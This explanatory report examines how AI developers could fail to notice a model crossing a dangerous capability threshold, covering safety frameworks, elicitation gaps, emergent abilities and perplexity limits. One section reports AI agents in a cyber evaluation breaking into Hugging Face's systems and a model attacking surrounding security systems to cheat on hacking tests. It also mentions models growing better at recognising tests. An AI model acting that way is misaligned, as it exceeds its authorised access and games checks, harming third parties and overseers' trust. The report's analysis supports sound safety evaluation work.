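# Could a frontier AI lab cross a dangerous capability threshold without recognising it?

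## What is a dangerous capability threshold, and what would count as missing one?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability yet built, whether or not its developer has released it. The skills that make such a model useful to a programmer or a biologist could also help someone break into computer systems or make a weapon. Since 2023 the leading developers have published policies on what they will do once that help becomes serious. The policies carry different titles; safety framework is the common term. Each contains a list of capability thresholds: levels of dangerous ability, written down in advance, at which stronger safeguards become due. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with such a policy, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. (METR is a research organisation that tests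 frontier models.)

Developers promise to add safeguards when a model reaches a dangerous capability threshold, rather than guard every model as if it were dangerous, which would be expensive and would block much harmless use. GovAI, a research institute, reports in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the first version of Anthropic's policy tied each capability level to required safeguards, and that the company promised to pause if it could not have them ready in time. Anthropic has since softened that promise, but its policy, like other developers' policies, still depends on someone noticing that a model has reached a threshold.

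### From threat model to safeguards

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives the fullest account of how a developer is supposed to notice that a model has crossed a threshold. Version 2, from April 2025, was the latest version known as of December 2026, but a replacement was under way. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it would "evolve" the framework, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* described the work as a rewrite. Six weeks later, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI said it was still working on a framework to codify its new training practices. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November 2026, describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before release.

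Defining a threshold begins with a threat model, an account of how an ability could lead to severe harm. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It tracks an ability closely only if there is a plausible path to such harm, the company can measure the ability, the harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy, and nobody could have caused the same harm with the tools of about 2021. Three areas qualify: biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI also studies a lower tier of abilities, such as nuclear capability and a model's ability to copy and sustain itself, but has not set thresholds for them.

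OpenAI then defines two thresholds in words for each tracked area. A model reaches the High level if it significantly increases an existing risk, and the Critical level if it creates a new kind of threat with no ready precedent.

A capability threshold is written in words, so a lab has to choose tests that stand in for it. A dangerous capability evaluation is a test of whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm, and OpenAI uses two sorts. Its automated evaluations each have an "indicative threshold", a score set in advance as an indication that the model may have reached the level. Its "deep dives" are slower and cost more, and include attack exercises by human experts, laboratory studies and work by outside evaluators. Both need good elicitation, which means getting a model to show its full ability. OpenAI's rule is to test at the highest settings, with a version of the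 model that almost never refuses, and inside the best available harness (the software that gives a model tools, memory and repeated attempts).

The results go into a report to the Safety Advisory Group, a body of OpenAI leaders from across the company. The group can find that the model has crossed the threshold, find that it has not, or ask for more in-depth investigation. The scores alone don't determine the finding, because the group also weighs how sound the tests were and any other evidence it has. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the group's recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

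The finding triggers safeguards, and the level determines when they are due. At High, protections against misuse must be in place before the model is released outside the lab, and its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) need stronger security. At Critical, safeguards are required during development, regardless of release plans.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets "alert thresholds" below its danger levels, so that a model triggers an alert before it could reach a danger level between full assessments. The gap between the two is called the safety buffer, and if progress speeds up, the company may test more often or move the alert threshold. The April 2026 version also introduced Tracked Capability Levels, which mark significant risks at lower levels of ability than the main thresholds. An outside review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*,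 considers these an improvement but calls the new governance section thin and finds that the framework still relies on internal judgement.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, states that the company cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. For the industry as a whole, it recommends that a developer at a threshold make "a strong argument" that the risk is low. This avoids tying a large decision to a test that may soon be out of date, but it also leaves outsiders with no fixed score to check the company's conclusion against.

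### Where the three companies draw the line

The table lists the three companies' thresholds in the areas most relevant to the argument. Either of two conditions is enough to meet OpenAI's Critical cyber level, and their exact wording needs more discussion than fits in a table.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber attack | High: the model removes bottlenecks to large-scale operations, for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws. Critical: see below. | No threshold for cyber attack as such among those for weapons, sabotage and automated research. | The minimum ability with which a model could cause severe harm by helping to develop, prepare or carry out an attack. |
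| Biological and chemical weapons | High: the model gives novices meaningful help in making known agents. Critical: it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the making of a biological agent without human intervention. | Lower: significant help to people with basic technical training in making and using weapons of catastrophic potential. Higher: a well-funded team can use the model in place of a world-leading specialist to develop new ones. | The same kind of minimum, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, with a lower Tracked level. |
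| Automated AI research | High: equal to giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, against a 2024 baseline. Critical: fully automated AI research. | Models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or progress accelerates dramatically. | Research ability that could, if badly managed, reduce society's capacity to handle AI risks, with a lower Tracked level. |

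The thresholds are broadly similar but differ in detail. Both OpenAI and Anthropic allow the speed of AI progress to serve as a sign that models are automating research. Anthropic would count a doubling of the rate of progress, if automation plausibly accounts for much of it and the trend points to more. Because gains in AI multiply, doubling the rate squares the yearly gain. Suppose a normal year brings three times the computing power and algorithms three times as efficient, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9. At double the rate, one year brings two normal years of progress, a gain of 9 × 9 = 81.

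OpenAI sets its equivalent threshold at a fivefold speed-up, meaning that a generational improvement, such as the step from its o1 model to o3, takes a fifth of the time that equal progress took in 2024, and that this pace lasts for several months. OpenAI calls this a lagging indicator and pairs it with a leading one, the arrival of a superhuman research agent. The two companies' measures are not identical, but a laboratory whose models had roughly tripled its pace could be past Anthropic's threshold and well short of OpenAI's lagging indicator. Whether a developer has missed a threshold therefore depends on which company's threshold is used.

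OpenAI has proposed a different kind of threshold. *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, argues for shared industry thresholds that would use perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, alongside other evaluations. A perplexity score is much easier to check than a threshold that describes a weapons capability in words. But perplexity measures general ability, so somebody would still have to judge which danger arises at which score.

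### How a sentence becomes a score

Turning the definition of OpenAI's Critical cyber level into tests takes a lot of judgement. A model reaches the level if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that, with no human intervention, it can search "many hardened real-world critical systems" for unknown flaws and build "functional" zero-day exploits for them, "of all severity levels". A zero-day exploit is a working method of using a flaw that the software's makers do not yet know about. The second condition is that, given only a general goal, the model can devise and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies" for attacking "hardened targets".

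In June 2026 OpenAI assessed its newest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, at High rather than Critical. According to Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6 gets better at cybersecurity* (2026), Sol could find flaws and produce parts of an exploit in OpenAI's tests but could not carry out a complete attack alone. Irregular, an outside security laboratory, found that Sol discovered unknown vulnerabilities in widely used software and in mobile devices but struggled against well-defended targets. Because Sol could already find zero-days in real software, the case against rating it Critical depended on the qualifying words "hardened", "functional" and "end-to-end" in the threshold's definition.

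OpenAI reached the opposite conclusion about its next model, Astra. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level, and on 1 September it concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model met it. Part of the evidence was Astra's score of 100% on ExploitBench, a test of building exploits from known vulnerabilities. Astra might have seen those vulnerabilities in training, so OpenAI also tested it on 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the engine that runs web-page code in the Chrome browser. Astra took control of the software far more often than Sol did while generating far less text, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

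The rest of the evidence came from experts who tested Astra against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Astra built a chain of browser exploits that escaped the protective sandbox and ran commands on the host computer as soon as the browser opened a file. It also combined several flaws in the operating system to go from an ordinary user's rights to full control.

This evidence meets some parts of the threshold's wording better than others. The exploits worked, and they used previously unknown flaws. But OpenAI doesn't say how many critical systems count as "many", so it is unclear whether a browser, an operating system and a browser component are enough. "All severity levels" might mean that the model must be able to reach even the gravest flaws, which Astra plausibly did, or that it must show exploits across the whole range, which would need more tests than the company described.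 "Hardened" has no stated standard either, and the High level uses "reasonably hardened", so the difference between the levels depends partly on the undefined word "reasonably". Nothing in OpenAI's account of 1 September directly tests the other condition, a whole novel attack from a general goal. OpenAI's plain-language summary is also a little looser than the threshold. It uses the phrase "many well-protected systems" and drops both "critical" and the severity levels. The *Safety overview* (2026), which OpenAI issued with the model's release two days later, uses much the same words.

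None of this makes the finding wrong. OpenAI generalised from a few very hard targets to "many", which is the cautious direction for a safety decision. But two systems are not literally "many", so a group that wanted the opposite conclusion could have used the same evidence to support it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on version 2, expressed moderate worry about the thresholds, "especially for cyber", and objected that the sections on safeguards give no level of assurance. The thresholds have a similar gap, because OpenAI states no probability at which "may have reached" becomes "has reached".

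### Four ways to miss a crossing

Because the wording is this loose, a miss needs a clear definition. A developer misses a crossing if a model has the ability that a threshold describes and the developer has not concluded that it does by the time its framework requires the safeguards. Under this definition, a false alarm is not a miss, and neither is a precautionary designation, in which a developer treats a model as past a threshold because its tests cannot rule the capability out.

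The simplest way to miss a threshold is not to test for the capability. Labs leave some gaps on purpose because they can't test everything. Anthropic's threshold for automated research covers energy, robotics and weapons development as well as AI, but its evaluations focus for now on AI research, which it considers easier to assess and more likely to come first. A model that could do the work of a top weapons laboratory would cross the threshold as written, but no test would be aimed at that ability. Rules about which releases need a full assessment leave other gaps. OpenAI covers incremental updates when they bring "unexpectedly significant increases in capability", so someone has to suspect the increase before the full process applies. Google DeepMind may skip the full assessment for low-risk releases to a few trusted testers.

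A developer can also miss a threshold by running the right test but getting a lower score than the model could have achieved. The elicitation gap is the difference between what a model does in a test and what a determined user could get it to do. In its rules, OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, because harnesses and prompting techniques keep improving. Google DeepMind notes in its rules that other actors may put far more effort into drawing out a capability than the company puts into assessing it. It makes an exception for AI research, where it expects no outsider to try harder than it does, so it also looks at how much its models are speeding up its own work.

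An undrawn conclusion occurs when a company already has evidence that a model crossed a threshold, but the responsible body does not find a crossing. The model may have beaten its indicative threshold, or an engineer may have watched it do something the threshold describes. This can happen because the frameworks leave the finding to judgement. When a model trips an alert at Google DeepMind, for example, the company may decide that the danger level is still distant and reset the alert to trigger at a higher level. That is the right response if the alert was set too low, but a developer could explain away a correctly set alert in the same way, and outsiders may be unable to tell the difference. An honest disagreement over what a word like "many" means in a threshold is a borderline case, and it counts as an undrawn conclusion only if the evidence met the threshold on every reasonable reading.

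A late conclusion is correct but comes after the model has been trained further or put into use. Whether it comes too late depends on when the company's safeguards are due. For High capability in biology, OpenAI requires misuse safeguards by external release. High cyber capability also requires safeguards against the model's own misconduct before large-scale internal deployment, meaning wide use inside the company. Safeguards for Critical capability are due during development, so a finding made a week before release may be too late. Google DeepMind requires deployment safeguards at its misuse levels only before external release, so the same delay could count as a miss at one company and not at the other. The wording of a threshold can also build in delay, since any crossing that OpenAI detected by its lagging indicator for self-improvement would already be several months old.

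A real case may involve more than one of these failures. Suppose a test in March underestimates a model's capability, the developer releases the model in April, and a better test in June shows that it has crossed the threshold. The developer has then both relied on a misleading score and recognised the capability too late. It is useful to establish whether, on the day the safeguards were due, the developer had no test result, a misleading one, or one that showed the capability but that it did not act on.

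### What a model can do and what it did

All four failures concern capability, meaning what a model can do when someone tries hard to make it. A developer can also miss behaviour, meaning what a model actually did. In July 2026, OpenAI agents working through a cyber evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Developers need monitoring to notice such events, and OpenAI acknowledged in August that it had focused its monitoring on internal deployments and its main frontier training runs, and had not covered every run in which a model used tools. It has since widened the coverage and now aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system flagging something of concern.

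A more capable model can be less likely to attempt an attack. After the break-in, OpenAI built a test in which a model faced very hard hacking tasks and could cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of the tests that simulated the original evaluation. Astra, the more capable attacker, never tried. Anyone who judged capability by conduct in that test would have wrongly ranked Sol above Astra.

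An agent that breaks into a guarded system has shown that it can, but we learn very little about an agent's limits if it never tries. This is why the Hugging Face attack is relevant to capability thresholds, and why people still dispute whether the models involved had already reached the Critical level when OpenAI rated none of its models above High.

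## If progress is gradual, why would a crossing go unnoticed?

The case for expecting missed thresholds starts from the premise that capability increases gradually, with no natural break at the point where a framework sets its threshold. Each model is slightly better than the last, so no single model stands out as the one that crossed it. People also judge a new model against the one they were using last month, which by then seems ordinary. If all of this is true, a lab could move from well below a threshold to well above it without the change being obvious at any point.

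OpenAI's fixed baselines of 2021 and 2024 partly solve the problem of the shifting comparison, because they don't rise as models improve. The wording of the cyber thresholds has no fixed reference point, so a tester who has watched several models break into ordinary software may come to read "hardened" more strictly than the people who wrote it.

### Smoke under the door

The best-known version of the argument is Eliezer Yudkowsky's *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of AI, concluded that no event would convince everyone that researchers were close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system as capable as people across most kinds of thinking.

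Yudkowsky's fire alarm analogy comes from a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Latané and Darley. Groups of three students filled in a questionnaire while smoke entered the room, and five of the eight groups neither reacted nor reported it. In later versions, students responded 75% of the time when alone, but only 10% of the time when sitting with two actors who pretended not to care. Yudkowsky interprets this to mean that people fear looking foolish more than wasting effort. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke is, but everyone who hears it knows that the others have heard it too, so they can leave without looking foolish.

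He expected AI to produce many warning signs but no clear alarm, because people could always argue about what each sign meant. Part of his reasoning was that the first impressive feats machines manage will tend to be those whose difficulty people had most overestimated. When the computer Deep Blue beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, observers learned something about AI, but they also learned that chess was easier than it had seemed. Discounting such a feat is often reasonable, which makes the habit hard to correct.

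Experts close to a breakthrough have also badly misjudged it. Yudkowsky cites Wilbur Wright, who told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, then helped to build a working aeroplane two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he oversaw one. Yudkowsky also describes asking a panel of AI researchers to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two offered tentative answers.

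It is unclear how much of this applies to a lab with a safety framework. Yudkowsky was describing researchers and a public with no agreed signal, and a framework is an attempt to agree on one beforehand. A commenter on the essay similarly suggested picking a somewhat arbitrary advance, if the signs are unclear, and training people to react when it happens. Another of Yudkowsky's points favours the labs. He argues that progress depends on the people who know most, and that Fermi no longer thought a chain reaction was far off in the last months before he achieved one. The lab that trains a frontier model is in Fermi's position. It has the test results and the staff who use the model every day, so outsiders' surprise is a poor guide to what the lab could know. But if the agreed signal depends on words like "many" and "reasonably", people can still argue about whether it has occurred, which leaves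 room for the same hesitation.

### How small gains add up to a large one

Gradual improvement at each step of a task can produce a rapid rise in the success rate for the whole task. Suppose that a cyber attack has 50 steps, all of which must succeed, and that a model completes each step independently with probability p. It completes the whole attack with probability p^50, which is 0.5% at p = 0.90, 7.7% at p = 0.95 and 60.5% at p = 0.99. A model that gets nine steps in ten right, and so looks competent in a demonstration, almost never finishes the attack, but improving by nine percentage points at each step would make it finish more often than not.

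| Success at each step | 10-step task | 50-step task | 50-step task, one retry allowed per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 34.9% | 0.5% | 60.5% |
| 95% | 59.9% | 7.7% | 88.2% |
| 99% | 90.4% | 60.5% | 99.5% |

A small gain in the reliability of each step raises the success rate more sharply on longer tasks. A relative gain of 1% per step multiplies the success rate on a 50-step task by about 1.01^50, or 1.64, as long as there is room to improve. The same gain multiplies the success rate on a 10-step task by only 1.10.

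The example may overstate how easily a lab could miss a crossing, because moving from 90% to 99% is a large improvement that cuts the error rate to a tenth. A lab that tested a new model each time the error rate halved would see success on the whole task go from 0.5% to 7.7%, 28%, 53% and 73%, a fast rise but one it could notice. Repeated attempts also make the capability easier to detect. With 20 tries at the task, a tester has about a 10% chance of seeing at least one success from the weakest of these models and an 80% chance with the next. An attacker can also try repeatedly, and 200 attempts with the weakest model would succeed at least once about 64% of the time, so whether that model "can" carry out the attack depends on how many failures the attacker can tolerate.

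Real steps are not independent, so p^50 can be too high or too low. A model that can notice a failed step and try again does better than p^50. One retry raises a step's success rate from 90% to 99%, since both attempts fail only once in a hundred. Success on the whole task then rises from 0.5% to 60.5%, although the model has not changed. A better harness can supply the retry, so a lab could cross the steep part of the curve without training anything.

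At the same average accuracy per step, a model also completes more attacks if its failures cluster in a few runs. If it misunderstands its target in one run in ten and fails every step of that run, but makes no mistakes in the others, it gets 90% of steps right on average and completes 90% of its attacks.

A single hard step has the opposite effect. Suppose a model never fails at 49 of a task's 50 steps but manages the other only one time in ten. Its average success rate per step is 98.2%, which would suggest a 40% chance of finishing if all the steps were equally hard, but its actual chance is 10%. Progress on the other steps doesn't help, while learning the hard one suddenly lets the model complete the whole task. A lab can monitor that step if it knows which one it is, but if it knows only the average, it will expect too much of the model for a while and may then stop worrying.

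### The dispute over emergent abilities

In the early 2020s, researchers argued about whether language models acquired skills in this way. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that it could not have been predicted by extending the trend from the smaller ones. One of their examples was three-digit addition and subtraction. Scores for OpenAI's GPT-3 models stayed close to zero while training computation grew by several orders of magnitude, then rose sharply at 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). Google's LaMDA models made the same jump only at 68 billion, so the skill appeared at different sizes in different model families.

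The most relevant example for a safety tester is a test called Word in Context, in which a model has to decide whether a word means the same thing in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 did no better than chance when given one example. Its developers suggested that the model's design or training objective might be at fault, and proposed training a different kind of model. Google's later model PaLM had the same broad design but was much larger, and it beat chance. The developers' explanation was technically sensible, but more scale turned out to be enough. A lab can make the same mistake if it rules out a dangerous ability because of a flaw in the current design.

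*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued instead that the jump came from the choice of metric. If a sum counts as correct only when every digit is right, a model that gets steadily more digits right will score almost nothing for a long time and then improve rapidly, which is the 50-step effect again. Quanta Magazine reported that when the researchers scored addition by how much of the digit sequence was correct, performance rose gradually and predictably with size, though other scientists said that this did not fully dispel the idea of emergence.

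Wei and colleagues had already warned that all-or-nothing scoring could make small compounding gains look like a jump. On six tasks, they found that the models' predictions improved at sizes where accuracy was still flat. But they argued that scoring could not be the whole explanation, because jumps also appeared on tasks where the model only has to choose among given answers. The improvement in predictions also did not show at what size accuracy would start to rise.

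The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) leaves open whether an ability should count as emergent if it appears abruptly when scored pass or fail but improves smoothly on a finer measure. The answer matters less for safety than it might seem. Pass-or-fail results matter to an attacker, since an exploit that is nearly right usually does not work, but a tester has more use for the finer measure because it shows progress earlier.

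Later work helps testers somewhat, but less than Schaeffer and colleagues' result might suggest. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models from scratch on the same data and compared their scores on 12 sets of tasks with their pretraining loss, the average error a model makes when predicting text during its main phase of training. Models with equal loss performed about equally well, whatever their size. On eight of the 12 sets, scores improved smoothly from the start as loss fell. On the other four, which covered examination questions and mathematical word problems in English and Chinese, models scored no better than chance until loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to improve. On the examination questions, this threshold remained when the researchers measured the probability the model gave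 to the correct answer instead of marking its answers right or wrong.

Even a smooth metric therefore does not always show a smooth rise. Du and colleagues suspect that the four tasks on which improvement began late were simply harder. If dangerous tasks are also hard, improvement on them may begin late too. The study shows that such thresholds can exist, but its models were small by present standards and its tests are old, so it does not show how common they are at the frontier.

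In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) pooled existing data on attempts to predict task performance from the loss of smaller models. After a suitable transformation of the scores, a straight line fitted closely in only 39% of cases. Apparently harmless changes to the experimental set-up could change the trend completely. These results suggest that it is hard to forecast when a model will gain a given skill, although a forecast can be useful without a close straight-line fit.

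### OpenAI's proposal to track perplexity

The most detailed recent account of gradual progress with abrupt results comes from Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI. In September 2026 he argued that labs should voluntarily slow model development until the industry has safety standards (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI chief scientist argues for AI research slowdown*, 2026). On 22 November he followed this with an essay, *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which proposed a way to measure the pace. Eight days later, OpenAI called for shared industry thresholds and also named perplexity.

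Log-perplexity is the same quantity as the loss that Du and colleagues used, measured on text the model has not seen. It is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave each token (a word or part of a word) before seeing it, so lower is better. At a log-perplexity of 0.99, the model typically gives the correct token a probability of about 37% (a geometric mean), and at 0.69, about 50%. OpenAI's 0.99 and the 2.2 in the earlier study are not comparable because they were measured on different texts.

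Pachocki thinks that pretraining creates a model's intelligence and that later work, such as prompting, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, mostly draws it out. He published the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, measured on company code kept out of training, and listed the abilities that appeared over that period.

| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | What appeared, according to Pachocki |
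|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Productive use of step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.8 | Above 45% | Transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 (expected) | 50% to 51% | Further transformative abilities, not known in advance |

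Mathematics is Pachocki's clearest case of a sudden change. OpenAI had used open problems as one of its evaluations for more than a year. After the company moved to a model at about 0.76, solutions began to arrive one after another in a Slack thread. Pachocki thinks the same could happen in pretraining research, possibly as soon as 2027, in which case AI would be speeding up the process that makes it more capable.

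He stresses that nobody could have known in advance which abilities would appear at which score. The next window is only 0.06 to 0.08 below the model that made the mathematical advances, no further than GPT-4 was below GPT-3.5. He writes that "we may not be testing for" the abilities he expects there "today". He is responsible for OpenAI's research, and this is an unusually direct admission that a lab can know a model is getting better without knowing what to test it for. He also expects current methods of checking a model's alignment to become less reliable and models to become better at recognising tests.

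Pachocki proposes common limits based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would commit not to go past a limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour, such as a successor to today's practice of reading a model's written reasoning. He also wants labs to agree, before they first use such models, on how to evaluate them and how to challenge the arguments that they are safe. PYMNTS pointed out that he named no first limit and no date. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) noted that neither his essay nor TechCrunch's report on it mentioned any other developer agreeing to the plan.

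Such a limit would come close to the fire alarm that Yudkowsky thought impossible. Perplexity is weak evidence that a particular danger has arrived, but a fire alarm is also weak evidence of fire. A fixed number is useful because people cannot easily argue about whether a model has reached it, and everyone knows in advance what should follow. The limit would not have to identify the dangerous skill, but models would have to reach it before they became dangerous, and there are serious objections to assuming they would.

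### What perplexity leaves out

Pachocki concedes that perplexity misses advances outside pretraining. Step-by-step reasoning, for example, greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its perplexity. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, observed that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar perplexity scores in OpenAI's own data, although the models are almost three years apart. Over that period, nearly all of OpenAI's progress came from reasoning and other work after pretraining. A perplexity limit set just below GPT-4's score would not have been triggered for most of that time.

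Mowshowitz also doubts how much the match between scores and abilities proves. Everything about the models was improving at the same time, so the lower score might not have caused the mathematical advances that came at 0.76. He relays a concern from the researcher Toby Ord that the shape of the curve could be an artefact of measurement, though Mowshowitz thinks this unlikely. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed how its models divide text into tokens, and it is unclear whether the published figures correct for that.

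The choice of text also affects the result. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* describes the evaluation data as a fixed snapshot of company code. Pachocki acknowledges in a footnote that skill at predicting code is a poor guide to the general ability of GPT-2 and GPT-3 because of their training data. The same could apply to any model trained on an unusually small or large amount of code.

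Comparisons between labs have the same weakness. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites 2025 work by Mayilvahanan and colleagues, which found that loss corresponds to capability across changes in model size, architecture and tokenization, provided the pretraining data stay the same. Competing labs train on different data, so a shared limit could not rely on this finding. Microsoft has shown that a direct comparison is sometimes possible. Its AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, reported a score of 0.819 for MAI-2 Base, close to that of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. But Microsoft had access to OpenAI's evaluation set and uses the same tokens, and Suleyman called this a special case. He suggested measuring error per byte of text instead, which would correct for differences in tokens but not in training data.

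*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows mathematically that the model with lower perplexity is not always the more accurate one, and that a more confident model gets a lower perplexity only if its accuracy rises enough to match. On a test with two options per question, one model might always prefer the correct option with 60% confidence, which gives a log-perplexity of 0.51. Another might be 99% confident every time and correct on nine questions in ten. Its log-perplexity is 0.47, which is the better score even though the model is less accurate. This mismatch is unlikely to mislead anyone about models as far apart as GPT-3.5 and Astra, but it could matter for two models on either side of a limit.

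Perplexity could also become least useful when labs most need it. Text is partly unpredictable, which sets a floor on how low perplexity can go, but nobody knows where that floor is. Pachocki expects that as models approach it, perplexity will fall more slowly while each small drop brings a larger increase in ability. Labs that set a limit near the floor would have to distinguish between models whose perplexity differs by perhaps a hundredth. Such small differences are hard to measure without a lot of held-out text, and according to Mowshowitz, OpenAI admits that the amount is small.

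### Does a steady trend help the tester?

Gradual progress can also make a missed crossing less dangerous. If each model is only slightly better than the last, the first to cross a threshold will be only slightly past it, and so close to the level the lab had decided to accept. The lab can also catch the crossing when it tests the next model. A sudden leap would remove both advantages. This argument is strongest for skills in which a little more ability brings a little more harm, provided that labs test often enough to keep the gains between tests small. It is weaker for attacks that require a long chain of steps, because a small gain in reliability at each step can turn a model that hardly ever completes an attack into one that usually does.

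Steady trends would also let a lab prepare. The research organisation Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which has risen at a roughly constant rate since 2024. If the next model will probably be better by about the usual amount, the lab can have safeguards ready before the model finishes training.

Research on predicting model performance supports the idea of gradual progress in general ability, but gives little support for assuming the same of a single skill. *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (2024) found that loss predicts average performance across many tasks, and left predicting individual tasks to future work. Averages follow a smoother trend because irregularities in separate tasks partly cancel out, and a sudden gain in a dangerous skill could be one of those irregularities. In a simple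 average of 40 tests, a rise from 5% to 65% on one test raises the average by only 1.5 percentage points, which would be easy to mistake for ordinary progress.

One aggregate measure can also show steady progress while another does not. Epoch's index kept rising through 2024 and 2025, while OpenAI's perplexity scores ended that period close to where GPT-4 had been. Perplexity then fell steeply in 2026, and Pachocki attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power. He credits this change in pretraining with the new abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics, but someone watching only Epoch's index would have seen little sign of it.

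OpenAI's recent cyber results fit a pattern in which models gradually learn the steps of a task but complete the whole task only once they can do the last few. Sol managed parts of an exploit, and Astra managed whole exploit chains. Two models are too few to show how steadily the capability grew, and the tests differed. Still, Sol's partial successes were a usable warning, which OpenAI had because it tested the components of an attack as well as the whole.

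The mathematical advances were visible for a similar reason. OpenAI had been giving its models open problems for more than a year before any model solved many of them, so the change stood out against the earlier failures. A lab can do the same for any danger it has thought of by keeping a test that current models fail and scoring the intermediate steps. If nobody has thought to test for an ability, the lab could infer from a falling perplexity score that something had probably changed, but staff would have to find out what.

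## How much can a model gain between two tests?

A dangerous capability evaluation measures a model's capabilities on the day of the test. The lab then trains the model further, gives it better tools or starts on its successor, and learns how much has changed only when it tests again. The safety buffer has to cover that change, so how large it needs to be depends on how fast capability grows, how long the lab waits between tests and how much of the model's ability the tests draw out.

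### A worked example

As an illustration, not an estimate for any real lab, suppose capability doubles every four months. Over t months it grows by a factor of 2^(t/4), which is 1.7 in three months and 2.8 in six. If the tests draw out only half of what the model can do, its true level is twice its score, so the buffer must cover a factor of 3.4 for tests three months apart or 5.7 for tests six months apart.

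Time horizon makes these factors concrete. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human would take, that a model completes at a stated success rate. Suppose the danger begins when a model can complete eight-hour tasks. The last column of the table then gives the longest time horizon at which the lab could safely wait for the next test.

| Doubling time | Time between tests | Growth between tests | Buffer if tests draw out half | Highest safe score |
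|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 3 months | 1.7 times | 3.4 times | 143 minutes |
| 4 months | 6 months | 2.8 times | 5.7 times | 85 minutes |
| 7 months | 3 months | 1.3 times | 2.7 times | 178 minutes |
| 7 months | 6 months | 1.8 times | 3.6 times | 132 minutes |

In this example, drawing out the model's full ability would halve the buffer, which helps more than testing twice as often. Moving from six-monthly to quarterly tests would shrink the buffer by a factor of 1.7 if the doubling time is four months, and by a factor of only 1.3 if it is seven months.

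Testing also takes time. If a lab tests every six months and needs another month to reach a conclusion, the buffer must cover seven months of growth, and the largest figure in the table rises from 5.7 to 6.7. But a buffer that is too large makes a lab add safeguards earlier than it needs to. If the tests had in fact drawn out everything the model could do, a lab with a buffer of 5.7 would have to add safeguards ten months before its model became dangerous.

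The example also assumes that danger grows at the same rate as the length of task a model can complete. Success at something like the 50-step attack can rise much faster, so a buffer based on average growth would be too small.

### How fast is capability growing?

A lab has to choose a growth rate before it can set a buffer, and estimates of that rate have changed a lot in a short time. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, measures the length of hacking tasks that models complete 80% of the time. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the institute's estimate of how long this length takes to double fell from eight months in November 2025 to 4.7 months by February 2026. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat both trends by a wide margin. AISI considers it unclear whether they mark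 a new, faster trend or an isolated break.

A lab that tested every six months and relied on the estimated doubling time of eight months would have allowed for growth by a factor of 1.7 between tests. At a doubling time of 4.7 months, the growth was by a factor of 2.4.

The 4.7-month figure stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out. It is less certain for the longest tasks, because only six of AISI's tasks take an expert eight hours or more, few experts have timed themselves on those six, and the newest models complete nearly all of them. AISI also limits each model to 2.5 million tokens per task, which keeps results comparable over time but understates what the models can do.

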